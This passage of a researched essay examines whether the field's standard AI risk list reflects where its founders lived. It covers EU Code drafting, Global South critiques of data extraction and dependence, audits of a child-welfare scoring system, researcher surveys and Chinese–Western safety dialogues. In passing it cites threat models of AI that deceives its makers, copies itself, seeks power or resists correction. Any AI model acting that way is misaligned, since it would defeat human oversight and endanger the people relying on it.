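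*Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a rights organisation that also published the English version of Klöver and Fanta's article. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but thinks superintelligence gets outsized attention while highly capable models already need urgent governance. It objects mainly to the order of priorities, as CAICT did in its ranking of the same year.

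### Where the Code's list came from

Nine independent experts led the drafting of the safety chapter. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on identifying risks. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament who now works at Stanford, chaired the group on governance. Their vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside FHI at Oxford, and two people who had helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute.

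The core community was therefore represented among the drafters, largely through Britain. But Schaake was known for her work on digital rights and democracy, and Bengio reached his views on loss of control after decades in mainstream AI research. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment, including the companies whose policies already contained most of the list. COMMUNIA's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) reproduces the first draft's comment form, which already invited comments on the proposed "taxonomy of systemic risks".

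The Code bases the four risks partly on "international approaches" and refers to recital 110 of the AI Act, a passage explaining the law's purpose. That recital closely follows the Hiroshima code of conduct, which Japan helped negotiate in 2023. Besides dangers close to the standard list, the recital mentions bias, discrimination and threats to privacy, so the drafters could have used it to justify a fifth named risk. They imported much of the list, then chose which parts would be compulsory.

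Political leaders had also picked up the core community's language. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the European Parliament about the "risk of extinction from AI". *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) traces the phrase to a warning from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco.

The Code's drafters had relevant research to draw on. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts in fields that included weapons, democratic processes and discrimination. The experts judged 27 possible safeguards and rated incident reporting, outside audits and risk assessment before release especially highly. Their ratings support several of the Code's procedures, but don't show whether the drafters could have reached the same four risks from the evidence alone, because the experts weren't choosing which dangers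 every company should have to assess.

The Code doesn't compare the evidence for loss of control with the evidence for discrimination either. The case for including cyberattack has since become stronger, most clearly when OpenAI could not rule out critical abilities in Astra. That helps justify the choice, but it doesn't explain how the drafters made it in 2025. Borrowing explains the list better, though the ideas came through governments and companies as well as members of the core community.

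In their statement, the drafters also advise the EU's AI Office to recruit from the hubs as Britain's institute does, by offering higher pay, hiring faster and travelling to California to approach people in person. Europe may need such specialists to check what companies tell it. But if the office hires mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, its staff will probably bring those companies' view of which dangers matter most.

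The Code and company policies are now easy to combine. METR wrote a model policy for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the Code's third draft and secondarily on its own comparison of company policies. The August 2025 version of METR's *Safety and Security Framework* calls the Code's four risks "primary" and leaves other risks to be identified case by case.

Harmful manipulation is the main sign of European influence on AI companies. The European drafters kept it on their list three months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion, and they described it partly as a threat to democratic processes and fundamental rights. Google added its own manipulation category two months later. The dates don't prove that Google was responding to the European list, but a European rule would have given the company a good reason to start testing for manipulation.

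## Africa, India and Latin America: exclusion, extraction and dependence

Views of AI's dangers differ within Africa, India and Latin America. In 2026 Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said that "our slumber" worried him more than AI did. By contrast, according to *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), Morocco's government has stressed the risks of advanced AI more than any other government in Africa. Campaigners in all three regions often disagree with their own governments.

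Three framings recur, and all three can apply to a single product. Extraction means companies take data and cheap labour from people who get little in return. Exclusion means developers leave people out of the design and testing of a system that will affect them. Dependence means a country relies on AI that foreign companies own and can change or withdraw.

### Extraction of data and labour

In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, Birhane (2020) compares technology companies with colonial powers. She argues that the companies take control by owning the systems through which people talk, borrow and pay, rather than by force as colonial governments did. In 2016 Facebook announced that it was mapping where people live across most of Africa, and justified the project partly as humanitarian aid. Birhane objects that the company had given itself authority to decide what counts as knowledge about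 the continent's population.

Birhane's account of lending apps shows how the harm might happen. A borrower without a credit history applies for a small loan and gives the app access to her phone. The app records what she browses, where she goes and how much she spends on airtime, then predicts whether she will repay. The lender keeps the data to improve its model and to steer customers towards whatever earns it money. If the model rates her badly, she gets no loan and has still given up her privacy. But she may instead get a loan that no bank would have given her, so calling this extraction requires showing that the terms are unfair, not merely that somebody profits. Birhane says she is rejecting a business model, not AI itself, and praises a Kenyan team's tool for spotting disease in cassava plants.

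Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) apply a similar argument to labour in *Decolonial AI*. They borrow the term "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlasted colonial rule. One example is the use of "ghost workers" to label the images and text that models learn from. Developers need huge amounts of labelled data, so they send the work to places with low wages and weak labour laws. The workers accept poor conditions because their other options are worse, and the profits from the finished model go elsewhere. Mohamed and colleagues concede that the work also brings income and flexibility, but a labeller can be better off with the job and still receive an unfair share.

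Mohamed and colleagues also describe "ethics dumping", in which an organisation tests a product abroad because the law at home would forbid the test or protect the people involved. Their main example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked on Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election. They write that it tried out its tools there before using them in Britain and the United States. That sequence fits Nigeria better than Kenya, because the company's best-known American campaign was in 2016.

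Some of their criticism directly addresses the core community's concerns. The Asilomar principles, which AI researchers and others drew up in California in 2017, dealt with autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence. Mohamed and colleagues call both issues critical, but complain that the principles ignored who would suffer first, since new weapons tend to reach conflict zones in poorer countries before other places. Their objection is about who is harmed and doesn't dispute the rest of the threat model.

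Two of these three researchers worked at DeepMind in London and the third at Oxford, while Birhane was a doctoral student in Dublin. Mohamed and colleagues warn that dividing the world into "the West and the rest" is crude, and that it can oversimplify people's lives and tempt scholars to speak on behalf of the oppressed.

### Exclusion from design and testing

The fullest account of exclusion comes from a team at Google in California. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, interviewed 36 researchers, activists, lawyers and other specialists, most of them in India, and reviewed AI systems already in use there. Their findings can be arranged as a chain:

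1. The data leave people out. Half of Indians had no internet access at the time, and most of these were women, rural people or Adivasis, India's indigenous communities. Women often borrowed phones, so one phone number could stand for several people.
2. Developers fit the model to people with plenty of data, typically middle-class men. Popular lending apps treated it as a good sign if an applicant phoned his parents daily, stored more than 58 contacts and played car-racing games.
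3. Officials adopt the system early and trust it. Delhi's police used facial recognition that reportedly couldn't tell boys from girls.
4. The people it fails have nowhere to complain, because the system has replaced the local official who used to sort out mistakes.

Interviewees also worried about apps that let users mark parts of a city as unsafe for women. The mostly middle-class users tended to mark slums and the neighbourhoods of Muslims and of Dalits, whom the caste system ranks lowest. If the police patrol those areas more heavily as a result, they will probably record more crime there, which would reinforce the original error.

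Copying a Western remedy for bias may not help in India. The makers of a facial recognition service used by police in eight Indian states tried to correct a Western model by retraining it on photographs of Indian film stars, but these stars are overwhelmingly fair-skinned, so the new data were also biased.

Several interviewees said that developers, including Indian ones, treated Indian users as "petri dishes" for their models. Many engineers come from privileged castes and have never faced the discrimination their products might repeat. Moving a research team from San Francisco to Bengaluru would therefore only partly narrow the gap in experience between developers and users. Sambasivan and colleagues chose interviewees who already worked with marginalised communities, so the interviews can't show how common these failures are, but they do provide plausible mechanisms that a tester could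 look for.

AI ethics research has also neglected non-Western settings. Sambasivan and colleagues reviewed the 138 papers from the 2019 and 2020 meetings of the leading conference on fairness in AI and found only one, on predictive policing in Delhi, that dealt substantially with a non-Western setting.

### Dependence on foreign systems

The argument about dependence is older than AI. Dependency theory, which Mohamed and colleagues draw on, traces the weakness of poorer economies to their colonial ties with richer ones. Birhane quotes an estimate that Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses, leaving local firms to write add-ons. That figure covers all software, so AI can at most add to an existing problem.

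For AI, the shortage of computing power matters most. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) reports that Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and about 2% of its data centres. Foreign companies are filling the gap. Huawei plans to spend $430 million on African data centres, and Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have announced a $1 billion project in Kenya.

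The hospital chatbot from the earlier example could do harm this way even if it never gave a wrong answer. Suppose it runs on a foreign company's model and a donor pays for access. Over several years, the hospital reorganises its records around the chatbot, nurses get out of practice at triage, and local suppliers give up for lack of customers. Then the donor's money runs out, the company retires the model, or the company's government bans its export. The hospital has to pay whatever the supplier asks or go back to a way of working that few of its staff remember. China's official list of risks already includes a foreign export ban of this kind.

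Charity can create the same dependence. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership on health, education and economic mobility in poorer countries, with part of the money given as credits for Anthropic's models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, expect the partnership to fund real services, but they worry that many projects will come to depend on one commercial model and that nobody knows what will happen when the subsidy ends. They would prefer that part of such money pay for tests that work with any company's model.

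### What a handful of audits found

Galdon Clavell and Magaard also tried to count how often anyone outside the developer examines an AI system already in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, which they call the Global South. They found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in ten years, or between ten and fifteen on a strict definition, and no full audit from sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. For comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the public sector of Latin America alone.

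Staff at Eticas, an organisation that sells audits, wrote the study, and much of their evidence comes from its own projects. The most detailed case is a system that scores 3.9 million children in an unnamed Latin American country, using 280 facts about each child and family. It sends local childhood offices alerts about the 5% with the highest scores. Eticas audited the system in 2019 and 2020 and found all four patterns that the study presents as typical.

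| Pattern | What Eticas found in the child-welfare system |
|---|---|
| Developers predict what is easy to predict | The system is meant to find children whose rights are at risk, but it predicts which children the authorities will separate from their families |
| A headline score hides the errors | The reported score was 0.94, yet the system missed 27% of the children whom the authorities did separate |
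| The model scores people it never learned from | Developers left 16- and 17-year-olds out of the training data, but the system scores them anyway |
| Bias survives the removal of sensitive data | Indigenous children got higher risk scores although the model had no data on who was indigenous |

The score of 0.94 means that, given one child who was separated and one who wasn't, the model will give the first child the higher score 94% of the time. This is easy to mistake for 94% accuracy. Only about 3 children in 1,000 are separated, so a model that ranks children well can still produce mostly false alarms. Among 100,000 children, about 300 will be separated and 5,000 will trigger an alert. At a detection rate of 73%, the alerts will include 219 of the 300 and miss 81. The other 4,781 alerts, about 96% of the total, concern children who will not be separated. Some of those children may badly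 need help, since many children suffer serious abuse without ever entering such a programme, but the developers didn't train the model to find them.

Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it, so nobody else can check the findings. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't know whether anybody acted on them. Because one unpublished audit supplies most of the detail, they also can't show that the four patterns are typical of a region.

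Eticas's published audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be getting worse, gives firmer evidence of unequal performance. The system had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits by 2021. Eticas examined 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of the warnings about men were correct, compared with 39.3% of those about women. The system also missed an unusually high share of the younger women who deteriorated.

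Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits are rare because nobody pays for them, even though there are people able to do them. Their projects were small and cheap. Between 2022 and 2026 they also carried out 13 lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with the German development agency GIZ, on systems such as a landslide warning model in Rwanda. The local teams shared their code and data willingly, but gained no certificate, contract or extra funding for fixing the problems the assessors found. Development agencies and foundations spend an estimated $350–600 million a year on AI, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard found none that requires an independent evaluation as a condition of funding.

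The argument explains why few audits start, but it explains less well what happens afterwards. A funder paid for the child-welfare audit, which then disappeared. In India, Amnesty International had the money and staff to audit a welfare system in Telangana but couldn't get access to it. One of the most damning examinations in the count came from a lawsuit, in which court-appointed experts found that the Buenos Aires police had used a facial recognition system to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the system's list of fugitives. Despite their slogan about funding, Galdon Clavell and Magaard call state capacity "the binding constraint" on whether AI does any good. Of their five requests to funders, a contractual right to publish might help most, because it would stop an embarrassed client from suppressing the results.

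The contrast with richer countries is also inexact, because the study compares its count of audits with 524 British firms that sell AI testing and related services, not with a count of British audits. In New York, where a law requires employers to have their hiring algorithms audited for bias, fewer than 5% of covered employers had published an audit.

### An African agenda for AI safety

Some researchers in these regions do work on catastrophic risk. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* has 25 authors, including people at universities and research institutes in South Africa and Ghana and a few at Oxford and Cambridge. It treats existential risk as part of AI safety, and organises its list of risks under the three headings of the 2025 International AI Safety Report: malicious use, malfunction and risks to society.

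The risks under those headings are quite different from those in a company framework. The first are surveillance, election interference and foreign influence, followed by cybercrime, abuse of women and girls, unreliable and biased systems, lost jobs and environmental damage. Africa's outsourcing industry makes the concern about jobs more credible. Kenya has almost two million digital workers, according to an industry association, and many of them do the kind of routine office work that AI agents are becoming able to do.

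There is no entry for biological weapons. The entry on loss of control mostly describes the danger that armed groups could seize AI-enabled military equipment, or that drones could kill civilians with nobody accountable. Only part of this resembles the core community's picture of a system that resists correction, so the shared term can make the two threat models look more similar than they are.

Segun and colleagues propose five measures:

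- Governments should base AI policy on human rights, starting with the people most exposed to harm.
- Africa should have its own AI safety institute, which would test local models and try to get enough computing power to evaluate frontier ones.
- Schools, universities and public campaigns should teach people about AI and its risks.
- An early warning system should detect deepfakes and disinformation campaigns, with tests in at least 25 African languages.
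- The African Union should hold an annual forum on AI safety and security, which could also bargain with technology companies on behalf of its 55 member states.

The warning system is the proposal hardest to reconcile with the rest of the paper. It would monitor social media, messaging and radio in real time so that authorities could act quickly. But Segun and colleagues also note that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition, and they cite Nigeria's reported attempt to gain the power to delete Twitter posts. The system could be used to find dissidents as well as deepfakes, and they don't say who would control it.

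Segun and colleagues argue that African governments have done little, citing a survey in which only 11 of 41 countries had any recorded activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Kenya was the only country with all three kinds of activity: government action, official policy and work outside government. The survey's data end in November 2023, so they exclude later work such as South Africa's 2024 draft policy framework.

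### What African governments talk about

In a more recent study, Iluobe and Selvan collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements made by ten African governments and the African Union from 2023 to 2026, along with the national AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union's own strategy. They judged the collection too small and varied for statistical methods, so they read every document and rated it by hand. They rated each strategy on its tone, how much it stressed development and safety, and how detailed its plans were.

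All 13 national strategies scored high on development. Morocco and Nigeria also scored high on safety, while four countries scored medium to high, South Africa medium, and the other six low. Iluobe and Selvan conclude that governments give too little attention to safety and, when they do address it, focus on near-term problems such as disinformation, biased algorithms and data privacy. They found little sustained discussion of slower and larger dangers, such as the concentration of power, dependence on foreign technology and AI systems with goals that conflict with human welfare.

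The ratings support a milder conclusion. More than half of the strategies reached at least "medium" on safety, and Kenya's discusses data colonialism and the power of platforms, which are long-term concerns. Two readers might also rate the same strategy differently, and the study reports no check on this. Its most important limitation is that it measures only how much governments say about a danger. Showing that they neglect the danger would also require knowing how much harm their efforts could prevent and what else the same officials could do with their time.

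One defence of these governments is that AI safety is a luxury for countries without reliable electricity. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has argued that Africa shouldn't even talk about AI until people have power. Iluobe and Selvan answer that disinformation and surveillance are already doing damage, and that decisions about suppliers and infrastructure will be hard to reverse. They add that large technology companies influence what governments regard as urgent. Their first reply is strong for elections but much weaker for misaligned superintelligence, which a Zambian official can do little about alone. For such risks, they recommend joining international bodies now, while the rules are still being written.

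The study is also linked to the core community. Its title plays on "cause prioritisation", the effective altruist term for choosing which problems to work on, and its authors thank people at an effective altruism conference in London. This link makes the findings weak evidence that concern about advanced AI arose separately in Africa, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### What campaigners and governments ask for

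Campaigners and governments both talk about fairness to the Global South, but they ask for different things. Two civil society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, told a UN dialogue on AI governance in July that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy" (*Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, 2026). They said a few American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, and blamed those companies for taking labour, minerals, land and water from poorer countries.

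They demand an end to "AI extractivism", accountability for companies throughout their supply chains, a fairer system for governing data, and public investment in computing power that the whole world could use. They also call for applying a rule from climate diplomacy, "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has duties but richer ones carry more of the burden.

Two months later the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, met in New Delhi. Their declaration promised access to AI, safety, security, international cooperation and digital skills, according to MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*. It did not promise restraint in developing frontier models. At their 2025 summit, the group's leaders had already declared that every country has the right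 to benefit from AI, develop it and use it, D'Auria reported. At India's AI summit in February 2026, 88 countries and organisations endorsed a call to share AI's benefits fairly, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

The campaigners object to how the AI industry makes its money, whereas the BRICS governments mostly want a larger part in the industry. China's membership makes a joint attack on the industry unlikely, since some of the companies the campaigners criticise are Chinese. Both sides would welcome more computing power outside the United States and China, although a ministry might accept a national data centre that the campaigners would criticise for its water use.

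MK, an Indian commentator, thinks safety and access belong in the same deal. He wants India to propose a temporary, verifiable slowdown of frontier AI, after the heads of several leading companies said safety work needed time to catch up. But he warns that a pause alone would freeze the present hierarchy, with American and Chinese companies at the top. Governments without a frontier company have reason to share that worry, even if they take loss of control seriously.

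### Are these AI risks at all?

Low wages, weak ministries and imported software all existed before AI, so a critic could call these general problems of development, and for some of the examples the critic would be right. Kenya's planned biometric identity scheme threatened to shut out minorities because it required documents that they had long struggled to obtain, such as birth certificates, and better software would not have helped them get those documents. Rwanda's landslide model is of little use unless somebody can carry the warning to the village. Data labellers need labour laws that are enforced, whatever industry buys their work.

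As a general rule, though, the objection would also exclude cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are older than AI but are on the standard list because AI might make them easier or worse. The same test can be applied here. A caseworker with a blind spot misjudges the families she visits, but one badly chosen target in a national scoring system affects 3.9 million children every month. Some of the faults Eticas found are also technical, and the developers could address them before the country grows richer. They could stop scoring teenagers on whom they never trained the model, and tell caseworkers how many children it misses.

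How much harm the system adds is still unknown. The audit compared the system's predictions with later separations, not with the judgement of caseworkers working without it, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard admit there is little evidence on whether AI projects in development work better than the alternatives. The ministry could find out by giving the alerts to some local offices and not others, then comparing what happened to the children.

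## Did location cause the field to choose these risks?

The field's founders might have drawn up the same standard list of risks (loss of control, weapons misuse, cyberattack and automated AI research) if they had worked in Toronto or Seoul instead of the Bay Area, Oxford and London. People in different places can have different concerns about the same system. A safety researcher in Berkeley might ask whether a hospital chatbot has hidden goals, a lawyer in Brussels would check its error rate for minority-language patients, and a health minister in a small country might worry that the supplier will withdraw it. These differences don't show that location shaped the list, because people in different places can disagree for reasons that have little to do with where they live.

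### The argument and its rivals

The causal argument has four premises:

1. The core community was small and closely tied.
2. Its members shared assumptions that were rare elsewhere.
3. Its filters, such as forum votes, grants and hiring, rewarded work that fitted those assumptions.
4. Other members would have chosen a different list.

If all four premises are true, the list depended on who belonged to the community. To show that location shaped the list, the argument also needs a premise that people joined the community, or came to accept its assumptions, because of where they lived. None of the four premises is about location, and a small, like-minded group can communicate entirely by email.

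Several other explanations fit the same history, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The hubs shaped people's views | People change their minds after moving to a hub, and each hub has its own priorities |
| The arguments were good | People with no ties to the core community reach similar conclusions |
| The frontier companies were nearby | Concern grows wherever people work close to the most capable models |
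| Believers moved to the hubs | Newcomers already hold the standard views when they arrive |
| The internet mattered more than place | Distant readers of the same forums and books think like people in the hubs |
| Money mattered more than place | Priorities change when the donors change, in every city |

More than one of these explanations can be true, and some are very hard to tell apart. Suppose 80% of safety researchers in Berkeley rank loss of control first, compared with 20% elsewhere. If Berkeley changes people's minds, most newcomers will rank something else first when they arrive and switch later, whereas if it attracts people who already hold the view, most will rank loss of control first on arrival. A survey taken on a single day would look the same either way. Researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they moved, which nobody seems to have done.

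The premise that the community was small and closely tied is the easiest to accept. Its core had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025 and was far smaller when Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing its founding texts. But subscribers to the SL4 mailing list were discussing Friendly AI while they still lived far apart, which suggests that some of the closeness came from the internet rather than from any one city.

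The filters, such as karma and grant conditions, are also well documented, but they explain how a list of risks survives better than how it began. They can't have produced Bostrom's 2003 chapter on the paperclip machine, because neither LessWrong nor Open Philanthropy existed yet. The main uncertainty is how rare the community's assumptions were and which risks other people would have chosen.

### Warnings from before the hubs

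In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities, and that people should expect them at some stage to "take control". In 1960, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained how this might happen by mistake. He warned that people who start a machine too fast for them to interrupt had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. He compared the danger to folk tales in which magic grants a wish too literally. The cleaning robot that covers up a mess in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also follows its goal too literally.

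I. J. Good added the idea of automated AI research in 1965. He argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines, which would design still better ones, and he called this an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Two of the four standard threat models therefore predate the Bay Area hub, and their authors developed them without an online forum or a grant from Open Philanthropy. This is good evidence that the arguments can persuade people outside the community that later adopted them.

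The warnings from Turing, Good and Wiener are weaker evidence that people anywhere would have thought of these risks. All three were mathematicians working in Britain or the United States, and they were not isolated from each other. Turing and Good had worked together as codebreakers at Bletchley Park, and Wiener had discussed his ideas with Turing on a visit to England in 1947. English-speaking researchers also know their own predecessors best, so they could easily have missed a similar warning in Russian or Japanese.

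No research field formed around the early warnings for about forty years, either. If good arguments were enough, somebody should have founded one in the 1960s. Computers then gave researchers nothing dangerous to study, but machines still couldn't hold a conversation when MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) started work. Something besides the arguments led to a research field, and a few determined people with patient donors were plausibly part of it.

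### How unusual were the assumptions?

Most AI researchers don't dismiss the possibility of catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. In October 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. After reading a short account of the alignment problem, 54% of respondents called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

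But they didn't generally think alignment was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. A second survey shows the same reluctance even more clearly. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed replies from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. In one question, the researchers could say in their own words what single thing worried them most about AI.

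| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

The last three rows add up to 8.4%, and the true total may be lower because one answer could fall into several categories. "Malicious use" overlaps with weapons misuse and cyberattack, but the example O'Donovan and colleagues quote is about armed forces and profit-hungry corporations, so counting the whole category as support for the standard list would be wrong.

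The two surveys are compatible, because someone can see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about criminals, perhaps because the criminals are already active. The core community differed from other AI researchers mainly in how it ranked dangers, since many of those researchers already took the possibility of disaster seriously. The premise that the community's assumptions were rare is therefore much truer of its priorities than of its beliefs.

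Neither research team was neutral. The 2023 survey had nine authors, at least four of whom worked at AI Impacts in Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy funded it. O'Donovan and colleagues, who study science and technology at University College London, argue that the survey's questions treated researchers as fortune-tellers and excluded other ideas of risk. They present their own figure of 3% as a "corrective" to AI safety's focus on speculative dangers.

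The wording of a survey question affects the answers. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the question was put. People who ignore such surveys may also differ from those who answer. About 15% of those invited took part in the 2023 survey, and O'Donovan and colleagues received usable replies from about 4% of the 99,516 people they invited.

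People's assumptions about the future seem to affect which dangers they choose. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, about 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. This supports the idea that shared assumptions guided the core community. But about 95% of those who thought such systems were inevitable named some other worry, so that assumption alone doesn't lead people to the standard list of risks.

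Exposure to the arguments is also associated with greater concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least concerned about catastrophe. In Grace and colleagues' survey, people who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction estimate of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. The arguments may persuade people who study them, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to study them.

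A public event at Harvard University shows how strong self-selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event began, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%. The average among the AI researchers in the 2023 survey was 16.2%. The event itself cannot explain this gap, though slightly different questions and two years of major AI progress may explain part of it. A job in Berkeley that requires people to move could attract an even more unusual group than an evening at Harvard did.

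### Researchers educated in Asia and North America

AI researchers do differ by region, but not in the way the location argument would suggest. In 2016, an earlier survey in the same series asked when machines would match people at every task. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a combined forecast of 30 years from researchers educated in Asia and 74 years from those educated in North America. China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, had medians of 28 and 76 years.

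The survey grouped respondents by where they earned their first degree, and many of the Asian respondents were working or studying outside Asia. A Tsinghua graduate who worked at Google in California counted as Asian. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the effects of education and upbringing than about the effect of living in a hub. If anything, it suggests that people keep some of their expectations when they move.

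In 2023, researchers educated in Asia again expected human-level AI sooner. They also gave a median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment of 10%, compared with 5% for those educated in North America or Europe. This suggests that concern about extinction is not merely a local habit of the Bay Area, since we would then expect researchers educated in North America to give the higher estimate.

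The Asian-educated group wasn't simply more pessimistic, though. On a broader question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, Asian and North American graduates both gave a median of 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome, while the Asian group gave 15% to an extremely good one and the North Americans gave 10%. People also tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the difference between medians of 5% and 10% may come from a fairly small shift in opinion.

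O'Donovan and colleagues' survey is newer, but their paper doesn't compare worries by region, except for a check that found no major differences for researchers in Britain. Their sample would be too small for most national comparisons. It included 714 people from 47 low- and middle-income countries, but 60% of them were in China or India, which leaves about six for each of the other countries. The survey was also conducted only in English, among people who had published in English.

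The best evidence in that survey that a community with different members would choose different risks concerns sex, not geography. Bias was the top worry for 8% of women and 4% of men, and 81% of the respondents were men. A community with more women might therefore have had somewhat different priorities even if it were still in Berkeley.

### Berkeley and London

If living in a hub shapes people's views, researchers in Berkeley and London should have different priorities. *There should be more AI safety hubs* claims that the British and Bay Area communities do, but gives no examples.

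FHI and its Cambridge counterpart worked on preventing misuse, while in Berkeley, MIRI supported research on deceptive alignment and METR proposed thresholds for companies. Government was also a more important employer in London, where Britain's AI Security Institute hired specialists to test models for ministers.

These are differences of emphasis within one conversation. Even the deceptive alignment paper had authors with ties to Oxford, and researchers in both hubs worked on loss of control. Shared forums, funders and friends explain this agreement better than anything specific to Berkeley or London.

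The nearby companies can't explain where the field's concern about loss of control came from. Bostrom published his paperclip example in 2003, seven years before DeepMind began and twelve before OpenAI. The field also had some influence on the companies, since people who already worked on AI safety later founded Anthropic.

Nearness to the companies better explains the weapons thresholds, which took their present form inside those companies from 2023. Developers could see that their models were getting better at biology, and they had to decide when to release them. Xiaomeng Lu's account of China, where official concern grew as Chinese models approached the frontier, also fits this explanation. Location matters in this case because of where advanced models are developed, which includes Hangzhou and Beijing, and the social life of the Bay Area has little to do with it.

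Funding better explains the field's growth than its origins, since Open Philanthropy made its large grants to FHI after *Superintelligence* was published. Takahashi's publicly funded work in Japan suggests that the book could spread concern about these risks abroad without funding from donors in a hub, though a single case doesn't show how often this happened.

### How Chinese scientists came to share the concern

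Chinese experts offer the most important test of whether the arguments persuade people outside the core community. Their views also matter politically, since *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that leading intellectuals help to inspire and frame Chinese policy, which doesn't all come from Xi Jinping. If several of these experts had independently concluded that people might lose control of AI, the case for the threat model would be much stronger.

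Chinese and Western scientists have had a good deal of documented contact. In October 2023, they met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The conveners were Yoshua Bengio from Montreal, Stuart Russell from Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from Tsinghua University.

The group met again in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed five red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers. This was close to the standard list. Later meetings took place in Venice and Shanghai.

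Six months after the Beijing meeting, the first official Chinese framework warned that future AI might gain resources and copy itself. The dialogues may have influenced the drafters, but the order of events doesn't prove it. China had also signed the declaration of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the drafters could have read Bostrom for themselves. Chinese contact with American computer science went back even further. Yao had taught at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton before he moved to Tsinghua in 2004.

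A report from November 2025 shows how closely Chinese and British work had become connected. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led it, and about 40 experts at Chinese and foreign institutions contributed. Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped run FHI and then the existential risk centre in Cambridge. According to AI Safety in China, the experts warned that AI could threaten strategic stability, international security "and even human survival". They named loss of control, cyberattack and the misuse of AI for weapons among the causes.

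They proposed that countries jointly restrict AI in sensitive weapons research and share early-warning tools. They also wanted emergency procedures for suspending a risky experiment or stopping companies from deploying a model. They complained that only a small group of countries took part in cross-border safety tests, so they wanted to put the United Nations at the centre.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh released the report at the World Internet Conference, which China's lead AI regulator organises. The venue gave the report a route to officials, but doesn't make it a separate Chinese discovery of the danger, and China's leaders didn't adopt the report there. Official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't mention its safety. Experts were still leading the discussion in China at that point. The legal scholar Zhou Hui likewise bases his case for a "safety valve"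 on warnings from leading AI scientists.

Other contacts are more informal. In the same month, Concordia AI helped hold an AI safety meeting alongside an effective altruism conference in Singapore.

Endorsements from several groups of experts are stronger evidence when the groups judge independently. Suppose each group is twice as likely to endorse a warning if it is sound as if it isn't, and a reader starts with even odds that it is sound. Endorsements from three groups that judged separately would raise the odds to 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. If two of the groups just repeated the third's conclusion, the odds would rise only to 2 to 1, or about 67%.

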